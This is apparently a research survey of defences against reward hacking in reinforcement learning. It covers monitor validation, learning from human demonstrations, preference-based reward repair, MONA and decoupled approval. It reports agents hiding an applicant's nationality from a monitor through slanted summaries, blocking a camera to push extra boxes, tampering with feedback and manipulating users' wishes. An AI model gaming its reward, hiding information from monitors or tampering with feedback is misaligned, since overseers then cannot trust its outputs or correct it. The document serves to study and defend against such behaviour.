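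*Steering RL Training* reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found two measures that countered this spread in a large model, inoculation prompting and a penalty based on a monitor that was always right. The penalty's success shows what detection could achieve at its best, but not how many missed hacks a model can learn from before its behaviour changes elsewhere. If a few are enough, a filter that catches 90 per cent of hacks may not be good enough.

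### Checking the monitor

To evaluate a monitor, developers need trajectories they already know are hacks or honest. In the coding experiments, those labels came from LeetCode's full set of tests, which is a correct reward. In practice, developers have trusted labels for only some tasks, and must use them to judge how well the monitor works on the rest.

A modest number of human labels can be enough to check individual verdicts. In the medical task, a language model judged whether answers agreed with a physician's. Wong and colleagues asked people to compare 50 pairs of answers without seeing the model's verdicts. Their verdicts matched the model's 96 per cent of the time.

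Recall is harder to measure, because the sample has to contain enough hacks. If 5 per cent of trajectories are hacks, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50. A monitor that catches 45 of them has an estimated recall of 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 96 per cent. In the filtering example, the hacks left behind could then make up anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of the data. The sample also has to include trajectories that the monitor didn't flag, because any hacks it missed will be among them.

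Before training, there may be almost no hacks to test a monitor on. *SimHack* (2026) therefore draws many answers to each problem from the untrained model, in two coding environments with loopholes. In the environment with a replaceable test function, the experimenters drew 1,024 answers per problem to estimate how likely a hack was. If a model hacks in one answer out of 1,000, 1,024 answers have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one hack, compared with under 2 per cent for 16 answers. But the experimenters knew the loopholes and could label the answers accordingly.

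A judge that scores well before training may not stay reliable during it. Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same recall before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge went on to solve 19.4 per cent of problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Wong and colleagues also found that optimising against a monitor can make it less reliable, though researchers dispute how to interpret this.

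Developers would therefore do well to keep checking the monitor during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows how this can work where an exact answer exists. Its tasks are based on small programs that allow or block a request according to ten features. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the experimenters can compute the right decision for each one. They deliberately damage a verifier and measure its errors against the exact reward before training. The model then trains only on the damaged verifier's scores, while the experimenters score the same answers separately with the exact reward to see how much the two scores differ at each step. Developers with hidden tests for a few hundred tasks could do something similar on a smaller scale, as long as they kept those tests out of the reward.

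## Human demonstrations as the trusted record

A recording of people doing a task shows acceptable behaviour even when nobody can write down a correct reward. Designers can use such demonstrations to teach a return estimator before the agent encounters a hack, to infer what the demonstrators wanted, or to set a score above which the agent gets no further reward. All three uses assume that the demonstrators did the task honestly. Inferring what they wanted also requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions.

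### Demonstrations as seed data

Opryshko and colleagues list human demonstrations as a possible source of seed data for MCVL, but they didn't test them. The return estimator would first learn from recordings of people, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same. The recordings would have to include the observed rewards. Designers wouldn't need to know what the hack is, as long as no demonstrator used it. Demonstrations also show competent behaviour, which would help most with coding agents, where random data are no use.

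Skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, which could weaken the filter. Suppose the demonstrators in Box Moving only step back and forth between two up-arrows. The reward model's training data then includes the +1 for each round but not the −1 for moving the box down. If the model learns to assign positive reward to all arrows, it will predict the same reward for rounds at the bottom tile as for honest ones. The two forecasts may then tie, and because MCVL accepts ties, the hack enters the buffer. An agent that explores the Safe version steps on down-arrows too and learns that they reduce its reward. Designers who use demonstrations may need to add some clumsy runs to provide examples of these penalties.

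### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. For language models this is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the experts' answers. Copying uses no reward, so there is none to hack, but small errors add up. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, because no demonstration shows what to do after a mistake. On average, it gets about half a step wrong in a 10-step task and about 37 steps wrong in a 100-step task. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a bound on this error that grows with the square of the task's length.

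*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to recover the goal behind the behaviour. It takes in the demonstrations, a description or simulator of the environment, and an assumption about how people choose. It then searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour makes sense, and designers train an agent on that reward. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the first algorithms looked for the reward under which the demonstrators most outperformed other policies. Most later ones assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that people usually choose well but make random errors:

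$$P(\tau \mid R) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G_R(\tau)\big)$$

Here $G_R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ under reward $R$, and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable demonstrator. Inverse reward design makes the same kind of assumption about a designer who writes a reward.

If the inferred reward is right, the agent can recover from situations the demonstrators never met and can avoid their random errors.

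### A state that no demonstrator visited

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two well-known kinds of ambiguity. The first is harmless, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The second arises when rewards favour the same behaviour in the environment where people gave the demonstrations but different behaviour elsewhere. In theory, observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of environment dynamics would resolve it.

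A hack can go unnoticed in the second kind. Suppose people demonstrate Box Moving in the Safe corridor, which has no bonus tile, and always step between two up-arrows. Reward A gives +1 when the box moves up and −1 when it moves down. Reward B gives the same rewards plus +5 for pressing the bottom tile. The table uses the simplified returns from the earlier calculation.

| Behaviour | Return under A | Return under B |
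|---|---|---|
| Step between up-arrows (demonstrated) | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Keep moving the box down, in Safe | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Keep pressing the bottom tile, in Full | −10.3 | 41 |

A and B give the same return to every possible behaviour in Safe, so more demonstrations there can't separate them. An algorithm that selects B has recovered the faulty observed reward, and an agent trained on B will go straight to the tile in Full.

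Demonstrations recorded in Full would help. A demonstrator who wanted B and knew about the tile would press it, so if she stays on the arrows, that is evidence against B. If the tile gives a bonus of $x$, a round there is worth $x - 1$ to her, compared with 1 on the arrows. Ignoring the time needed to reach the tile, her behaviour is consistent with any $x$ up to 2, and a bonus below 2 wouldn't draw an agent to the tile either.

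A hack that demonstrators knew about and declined to use is much less of a problem than one they couldn't reach or hadn't discovered. For instance, nobody knew about the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's sandbox, so ordinary demonstrations would have contained no examples of people declining to use them.

People also overlook things that are in plain view. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that standard IRL treats all demonstrations as equally informative, although demonstrators pay more attention to some features of a task than to others. Its method directs their attention to the neglected features and collects more demonstrations. The algorithm then assumes that both sets reflect the same underlying reward but differ in reliability.

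A reward may also separate good behaviour from bad and still be poor for training. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to search for rewards that explain demonstrations in BabyAI, a set of small instruction-following tasks. The recovered rewards were highly accurate, but agents trained on them sometimes failed to learn the right behaviour until the language model added shaping terms. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes learning a reward that only distinguishes a demonstrator's answer from an unrelated one. This reward can help a model do as well as the demonstrator, but the paper stresses that it is not the true reward. Reusing it for another task may therefore be risky.

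### Aiming for the demonstrator's score

Designers who already have an imperfect reward can use demonstrations to limit how hard the agent pursues it. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD). For each prompt $x$, a reward model scores the language model's answer $y$ and a demonstration $y_d$. Training then maximises

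$$-\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_d)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the demonstration scores 4, an honest answer 3 and a hack 10. Ordinary training favours the hack, while RCfD gives the honest answer −1 and the hack −36. But RCfD gives a milder hack that scores exactly 4 a value of 0, the highest possible.

In their first experiment, Rita and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to continue Wikipedia articles. The reward was the likelihood that a frozen copy of the model assigned to the text. Maximising this reward produced repetitive, unnatural sentences. RCfD kept the average reward within 1 per cent of the human text's average, even for passages longer than those used in training.

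They then trained the model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a penalty, the model got nearly the highest possible reward, but its naturalness rating fell almost to zero. RCfD produced reviews about as natural as those from SFT and more reliably positive. A KL penalty with a well-chosen weight also worked, but finding that weight took many training runs.

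The third experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Another language model judged whether each summary succeeded.

| Training | Average reward | Length (tokens) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for comparison | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 |
| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 |
| Reward alone | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 |
| Reward with tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 |
| RCfD, also matching length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 |

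Training on the reward alone did no obvious damage here, so this experiment is a weak test of protection against hacking. It does show that a model can match the demonstrators' reward without writing like them. RCfD reached that reward with summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrators'. The summaries became shorter only when the experimenters added length as a second score to match, and designers can do that only for features they have thought of.

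### Relearning the reward during training

More recent methods compare the agent's answers with the demonstrations throughout training. They build on generative adversarial imitation learning (2016), in which a discriminator like ORPO's learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrators'. The agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a demonstrator's. As the agent changes, the discriminator trains on its new behaviour.

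This offers some protection in states that no demonstrator visited. An agent that starts pressing the +5 tile produces trajectories unlike any demonstration, and the discriminator learns to give them a low reward. If demonstrations are a fraction $\mu$ of the behaviour of some kind that the discriminator sees, relative to their total, and the agent's frequency is $\pi$, the ideal discriminator gives that behaviour a probability of $\mu/(\mu+\pi)$ of coming from a demonstrator. The reward is the logarithm of this probability. Suppose that 1 per cent of the demonstrations contain a hack:

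| Agent's hacking rate | Reward for a hack | Reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| 1% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10% | −2.40 | −0.65 |

Training therefore pushes the agent's rate of hacking towards the demonstrators' rate, whether it starts higher or lower. This has much the same effect as penalising distance from a reference policy, with the demonstrators as the reference.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use a discriminator whose only inputs are eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics and a language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations in their main experiment, half for adults and half for children. The researchers compared trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the original model, using another language model as judge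 and excluding ties.

| Training | Wins, 4,000 demonstrations | Wins, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| SFT, then training on the two ratings | 73.8% | not reported |
| SFT, then training on the inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The two ratings were also inputs to the inferred reward. Maximising them directly made the model worse than SFT alone, while learning what values they took in good answers made it better. The drop looks like over-optimisation of the ratings, though the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Without SFT first, the two rewards did equally well (about 72 per cent with 4,000 demonstrations). Wiliński and colleagues warn that using a small set of features doesn't prevent over-optimisation, and found a shortcut that exploited length. The discriminator can't detect a hack that leaves all eight features unchanged.

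*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaces the features with a critic that reasons in words. One language model serves as both policy and critic. It answers a question as the policy, then as the critic compares this answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns reward for fooling the critic. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way beat methods without a verifier by 13.7 percentage points and nearly matched a model trained with one. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on harder mathematics.

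The policy may find incorrect answers that fool the critic, although it has no test file to edit as the models in *Countdown-Code* did. Cai and colleagues keep old answers in the critic's training data so that the critic doesn't forget them. Otherwise the policy could presumably return to a trick the critic had once learned to recognise. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar adversarial method to the reasoning that leads to an answer.

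Demonstrations can also supplement a verifier. Wiliński and colleagues describe VARL, a 2026 method by Damani and others, which combines a discriminator with verifiable rewards to reduce the incentive to exploit the verifier.

*IR$^3$* (2026) uses IRL to repair a language model after training. It splits the reward into a clean component and a hacking component, and proposes four remedies: training on the clean component alone, subtracting the hacking component, capping it, or using both components to select answers for further training. The remedies depend on assigning each feature to the right component.

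### Preferences, habits and mistakes

All these methods take demonstrations as a guide to what people want, but people also act from habit and make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't separate wishes from mistakes. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Even an observer who knows that policy perfectly can explain it in very different ways, as with someone who always steps on the up-arrows in Box Moving:

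| What she wants | How she chooses | What an agent with her goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| The box to go up | Sensibly | Move the box up |
| Nothing | From fixed habit | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what she does | Takes the most rewarding next action | Copy her, mistakes included |
| The box to go down | Always picks the worst action for her goal | Move the box down |

A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$ produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. By the No Free Lunch theorem, an agent that can't narrow down the reward risks at least half of the worst possible regret. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the perverse planner in the last row can fit her behaviour there too.

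Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The planner and reward in each explanation together generate $\pi$, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The habit and copying explanations add only a few lines to that program. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is about as long.

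A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include her biases in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. They reply that no reasonable language would do this, but they have no agreed definition of "reasonable".

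They don't consider the problem hopeless. People judge each other's wishes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible. Designers can build in such *normative assumptions*. One is noisy rationality, which excludes the perverse demonstrator. However, an agent that assumes it will treat a mistake people make repeatedly as something they want. If programmers habitually skip unusual test cases, for instance, the agent may infer that those cases don't matter.

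*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores learning human biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. The attempt starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent, so it still assumes a starting point.

Irrationality can even be informative if the agent models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of the rewards on either side, but an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the agent which one she prefers.

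The copying explanation is fairly harmless for a defence against reward hacking, since an agent that adopts it only imitates the demonstrator. The perverse explanation would be a disaster, but few designers would take it seriously. The more realistic danger is an ordinary bias that is missing from the designers' model of people.

### An agent that misreads its supervisor

The agent may also misperceive the person's action. Everitt and colleagues examine this in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, where a person and an agent act in the same environment and only the person knows the reward. They construct a case in which faulty observations mislead the agent, although some researchers had argued that such an agent has no reason to corrupt its observations because it treats them only as evidence.

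Their example has two states, which can be pictured as a kitchen and a bathroom. The agent can choose a room itself or leave the move to its supervisor. When it does the latter in the bathroom, it always sees her press "stay", yet half of the time they end up in the kitchen. Two explanations fit:

- She wants to be in the kitchen and presses "leave", which works half of the time, but the agent misreads the button.
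- She wants to be in the bathroom and presses "stay", which works half of the time.

Both explanations predict the same observations, so watching for longer doesn't help the agent tell them apart. If the agent thinks that misreadings are rare, it concludes that she prefers the bathroom and stays there for good. If the first explanation is true, staying is the worst thing it could do. The kitchen provides no correction, because her choices there have no effect on where they go.

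As with other sensor faults, a second source of information would help, such as her answer to a question in the kitchen, if the agent understands her correctly there. Everitt and colleagues note that this failure case was much harder to construct than one for an ordinary reinforcement learner, so agents that learn from people's actions may be less vulnerable.

An agent that acts while it learns can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. If the agent assigns even a small probability to people wanting whatever they end up doing, it may gain by steering them towards wishes that are easy to satisfy. Recording the demonstrations before the agent acts prevents it from influencing them.

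### Cost, shortcuts and better agents

RCfD needs a demonstration for every training prompt. For prompts without one, Rita and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the demonstrator's score. Some fields already have plenty of human-written examples, such as the highly rated Stack Exchange answers that Cai and colleagues mention. Model-written demonstrations are cheaper, but designers then have to trust the model that wrote them, and in *Countdown-Code* trusting that model was a mistake.

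People take shortcuts too. A programmer under time pressure may write code that passes the visible tests but few others. SFT copies this habit, IRL may treat it as a preference, and a discriminator rewards it until the agent does it as often as the programmers. Designers can remove such examples if they can recognise them, which again requires a monitor or a judge.

Demonstrations give the least guidance when the agent could outperform the demonstrators. If a demonstration scores 4, RCfD penalises an answer that scores 5 as much as one that scores 3. Cai and colleagues reward their critic for identifying the expert's answer, so the policy can lose reward for an answer that is recognisably better. IRL does let an agent pursue the inferred reward further than the demonstrators did, but the agent then reaches states where their behaviour did little to determine that reward. In HalfCheetah, the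 faulty sensor yields reward only at high speed, so demonstrations from a slow runner would contain no evidence about whether to exploit it.

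## Human preferences and approval in place of a trusted reward

People can often tell which of two runs is better even if they couldn't have produced either. For example, someone who couldn't program HalfCheetah to run can still see whether it is running or scraping its nose along the ground. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) uses such comparisons to correct a faulty reward. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) requires more of people, because an overseer has to judge each step before its results are known.

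### Correcting a reward instead of replacing it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually learns a whole reward function from people's comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes keeping the designers' reward $R$ and learning only a correction $g$, so that the agent trains on $R + g$. A reward with a loophole may be correct in nearly every other situation, in which case fixing it should take fewer comparisons than learning a new one.

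Both approaches need a rule that links comparisons to rewards. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer run $\tau_1$ to run $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))}},$$

where $G$ is the return. A run that is 1 point better wins 73 per cent of its comparisons, and one that is 3 points better wins 95 per cent. PBRR chooses the correction that minimises

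$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(R+g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction along a run. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is small when the corrected reward predicts people's choices well. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages any correction to pairs of runs that the designers' reward already ranks as people do. For pairs that the designers' reward ranks wrongly, the $\lambda_2$ term discourages changes to the reward of the run people preferred, so the least penalized fix is to lower the reward of the other run.

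In Box Moving, an agent that keeps pressing the +5 tile earns an observed return of about 41, while a reference policy on the up-arrows earns about 10. A person who watches both prefers the run on the up-arrows. The correction could match this preference by adding more than 31 points to that run or by subtracting more than 31 from the run at the tile. The $\lambda_2$ term favours the second.

Adding points to the preferred run would keep the agent too close to the reference policy. This happened in the paper's version of the tomato gridworld, where the reference policy watered only some of the tomatoes. Without the two $\lambda$ terms, the corrected reward overvalued what the reference policy did, and the agent didn't look for the other tomatoes.

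### Choosing which runs to compare

PBRR repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. Record $k$ runs of this policy and $k$ runs of a reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each of the $k^2$ pairs.
4. Fit the correction again, using all the comparisons so far.

A policy trained on a faulty reward tends to adopt behaviour that the reward overvalues, so people can see the hack without having to know about it beforehand. They can compare the trained policy with the reference policy.

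An example, adapted from the paper with invented numbers, shows how quickly this can work and where it can get stuck. An agent chooses one room to clean, and the reference policy always chooses the bedroom.

| Room | Designers' reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attic | 10 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 5 | 6 |
| Bedroom | 3 | 4 |
| Garage | 1 | 10 |

The agent first cleans the attic. People prefer the bedroom, so the correction lowers the attic's reward below 3, and the agent cleans the kitchen instead. A single comparison has produced a policy better than the reference. If there were 100 rooms and the designers compared random pairs, they would need about 50 comparisons on average before a pair included the attic.

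But the agent never tries the garage. People prefer the kitchen to the bedroom, and the designers' reward ranks them the same way, so nothing changes from then on. PBRR is better at removing undeserved reward than at finding reward the designers left out.

The paper's regret bound applies to a version of the method that explores more to avoid getting stuck. When comparing the usual two policies would give too little information, this version compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Its total regret over $T$ rounds then grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the intended return is a weighted sum of features that the designers already know, and that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The experiments left out the extra exploration, which is intractable with neural networks, so the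 bound doesn't apply to their results.

A separate theorem shows that, in the simpler version, if training produces the same policy two rounds in a row, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The policy is optimal for a corrected reward that agrees with every comparison so far, including comparisons between its own runs and the reference policy's. People must therefore have judged its runs at least as good. This argument assumes that people compare every pair of runs the two policies could produce, make no errors, and judge each run by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The experiments used noisier judgements based on total reward.

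### What the comparisons achieved

The researchers tested PBRR in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, using a harder tomato layout. The reference policies for traffic and glucose were trained on only a few demonstrations.

| Environment | Steps per run | Runs from each policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | 100 | 19 | 361 |
| Traffic | 300 | 19 | 361 |
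| Glucose | 5,760, split into three parts | 39 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | 192 | 79 | 6,241 |

After two corrections, PBRR did much better than all the alternatives in three environments and as well as learning a reward from scratch in the fourth, traffic. By the end it matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, averaged over three training runs, and outperformed the reference policy in each. It also did better than the distance penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, even though the researchers had used the intended reward to choose the best settings for those penalties.

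Unlike PBRR, a learner starting from scratch in the tomato gridworld had to learn what tomatoes were worth. In many of its 1,800 comparisons, the better run visited more tomatoes. From these it wrongly learned to reward simply being in a cell with a tomato, so the agent stopped at one tomato and stayed there.

Optimising the corrected reward for longer was not always safe. It gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic environments, but in the glucose environment the intended return eventually fell.

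A program, rather than people, produced the comparisons in these experiments from the intended reward, with some random errors, so the results show what PBRR can do with a judge who is right on average. At a minute per comparison, one round in the pandemic simulator would take a person 104 hours. Ranking the 158 runs would be quicker, but the person would still have to weigh up lockdown policies over 192 steps. If people consistently overlooked the political cost of lockdowns, which the designers' reward omits, their comparisons would not correct that error.

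### Approving a step before its outcome is known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent hacks that people might not recognise even after watching the whole run. They concentrate on *multi-step* hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the step that sets up a hack because of the reward that comes later. MONA removes this link by training each action only on

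$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. The agent gets no credit for what actually happens afterwards. It can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its current approval, so it may learn to make a bad step look good. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step.

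### A loan application with a hidden nationality

One of their experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to decide on invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The experimenters chose the "correct" decisions so that ignoring nationality would lower the model's score. These decisions matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70 per cent of the time.

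The model first summarises the application, and a second model deducts up to 1 point if the summary refers to nationality. The first model then sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the application, scoring +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A model that decides by income and expenses scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while one that knows the nationality can score 1.

The summary can convey the nationality through its tone, without mentioning it. The table shows the reward each kind of summary receives in training if the model makes the best use of the summary in the second step.

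| Summary | Deduction | Average reward for the decision | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| States the nationality | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hints at it through tone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the hints, and the model learned to use them. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. The model's summary described her finances favourably, but when the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little money left over. The second model hardly ever made a deduction, because its penalty had trained the first model to hide the nationality. Any monitor whose verdicts feed into ordinary training runs this risk.

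With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, the most it could earn honestly. Changing the nationality barely affected its results but sharply lowered the scores of the model with ordinary training. The two methods differed only in whether the reward for the decision counted towards the summary.

MONA gives a neutral summary and a slanted one the same credit, so it doesn't teach the model to avoid slanted summaries. If the model already writes them for another reason, training on the second step could teach it to use the hints. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may stumble on the first half of a hack, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

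In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but wrote better code. It could still have cheated in a single step by writing code that returned the answers its tests expected.

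### An overseer who already knows the answer

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, shows how much MONA depends on the approval. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The observed reward is +1 for each box, while the intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01.

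Suppose the honest solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 15, and that a first step towards blocking the camera leaves the agent 7 steps from the honest solution. (The step counts are invented.)

| First step | Ordinary training: whole observed return | MONA: immediate reward plus approval |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the honest solution | 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 | −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94 |
| Towards blocking the camera | 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 | −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92 |

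Approval here is the return an honest agent could still earn after the step. A detour towards the camera only delays an honest agent, so it lowers approval slightly.

To compute this approval in Camera Dropbox, the experimenters found the best policy for the *intended* reward, so the overseer's forecasts supplied a trusted reward. An overseer who accurately forecast the observed reward instead would have approved of blocking the camera. The paper also proves that MONA with ideal approval finds the best policy, but "best" is measured by the environment's own reward, so if that reward is faulty, ideal approval would lead to the hack.

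The approval doesn't have to be perfect, though. When the experimenters added random noise to it, the agent could still do well without hacking if it planned a suitable number of steps ahead. When it planned too far ahead, it hacked again. Without a known intended reward, designers would find it hard to tell how many steps are too many.

Overseers who check what a step leads to in order to improve their forecasts can end up approving reward hacks. In the loan task, the experimenters had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as the approval. The trained model soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the frozen copy picked up the hints. Asking better forecasters has a similar risk. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the hints, correctly predict a high reward, and so cause the overseer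 to approve the hack.

### Learned approvers

In practice, a model would probably have to learn to give approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this with two small classifiers. One estimates how likely an action is to belong to the intended behaviour, the other how likely it is to belong to the hack, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Hacks | Intended behaviour |
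|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from the intended reward | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are results the original project released, and Heath did not repeat that training. The last row comes from a trial of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Most of the trials used a single training run.

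The absence of hacks in the last row is weak evidence of safety because the agent failed at the task in most episodes, and an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. Heath makes the same point and notes that longer training could lead either to better performance or to hacking. The classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacks, so someone had to know about the hack already. This approver therefore lacks MONA's main advantage, which is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise hacks.

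### Hindsight and foresight

PBRR and MONA fail in different places because they rely on different human judgments. PBRR would probably not have fixed the loan task. If people compared a run with slanted summaries to one with neutral summaries, they would see polite summaries in both but more correct decisions in the slanted run. They would prefer the slanted run, so PBRR would not change its reward. MONA avoids this because the overseer never rewards a summary for the decision that follows.

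A program that returns stored answers can earn full reward in one step, so MONA offers no defence against it. A person who compares this program with one that solves the task can see what is wrong, and PBRR can then lower the first program's reward.

Relying on an overseer's foresight also limits what an agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues discuss move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. People could recognise it as brilliant in hindsight only because Go has an exact rule for who wins. In a task without such a rule, a person who sees a baffling step followed by a high score may not be able to tell whether the step was brilliant or a hack.

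Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of January 2025. They expected MONA to become useful once agents could hide their hacks from monitors. Designers who adopt it have to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which becomes harder as agents learn to do more in a single step.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

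An overseer's good judgement is no help if the agent can alter the feedback before learning from it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* addressed this problem before MONA. In each state, the agent carries out one action but learns only from approval of another, drawn independently from the same policy. Theorem 19 of Everitt and colleagues relies on views of a state from other states, whereas in decoupled approval the agent asks about another action in the same state.

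Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. The agent currently presses the button half the time.

| Action the agent asks about | Deserved approval | Feedback if it also takes that action | Average feedback if it draws the two separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

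If the agent asks about the action it takes, pressing the button gets all of the extra 10 points. If it draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, the answers for both work and the button are inflated by 5 points on average, and work stays 1 point ahead. The agent therefore learns to work without being told that the button is off limits.

If the button raised only the feedback about pressing buttons, breaking the assumption of equal tampering, the averages would be 1 for work and 5 for the button, and the agent would learn to press it. The method also assumes that the supervisor's untampered approval takes long-term consequences into account. It was tested in a simulated 3D world, using artificial approval that was correct by design. Agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did their task well, while standard learners tampered.

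### Agents that influence what they learn

An assistant can influence its user's feedback without tampering with it. Like the system with the manipulative advertisements, it might steer the user towards wishes that are easier to satisfy, and the user's feedback would then be sincere.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Such an agent may push the learning process in one direction, refuse to learn, or "learn" facts it already knows. It may even choose actions that are worse than some alternative under every reward function it considers possible.

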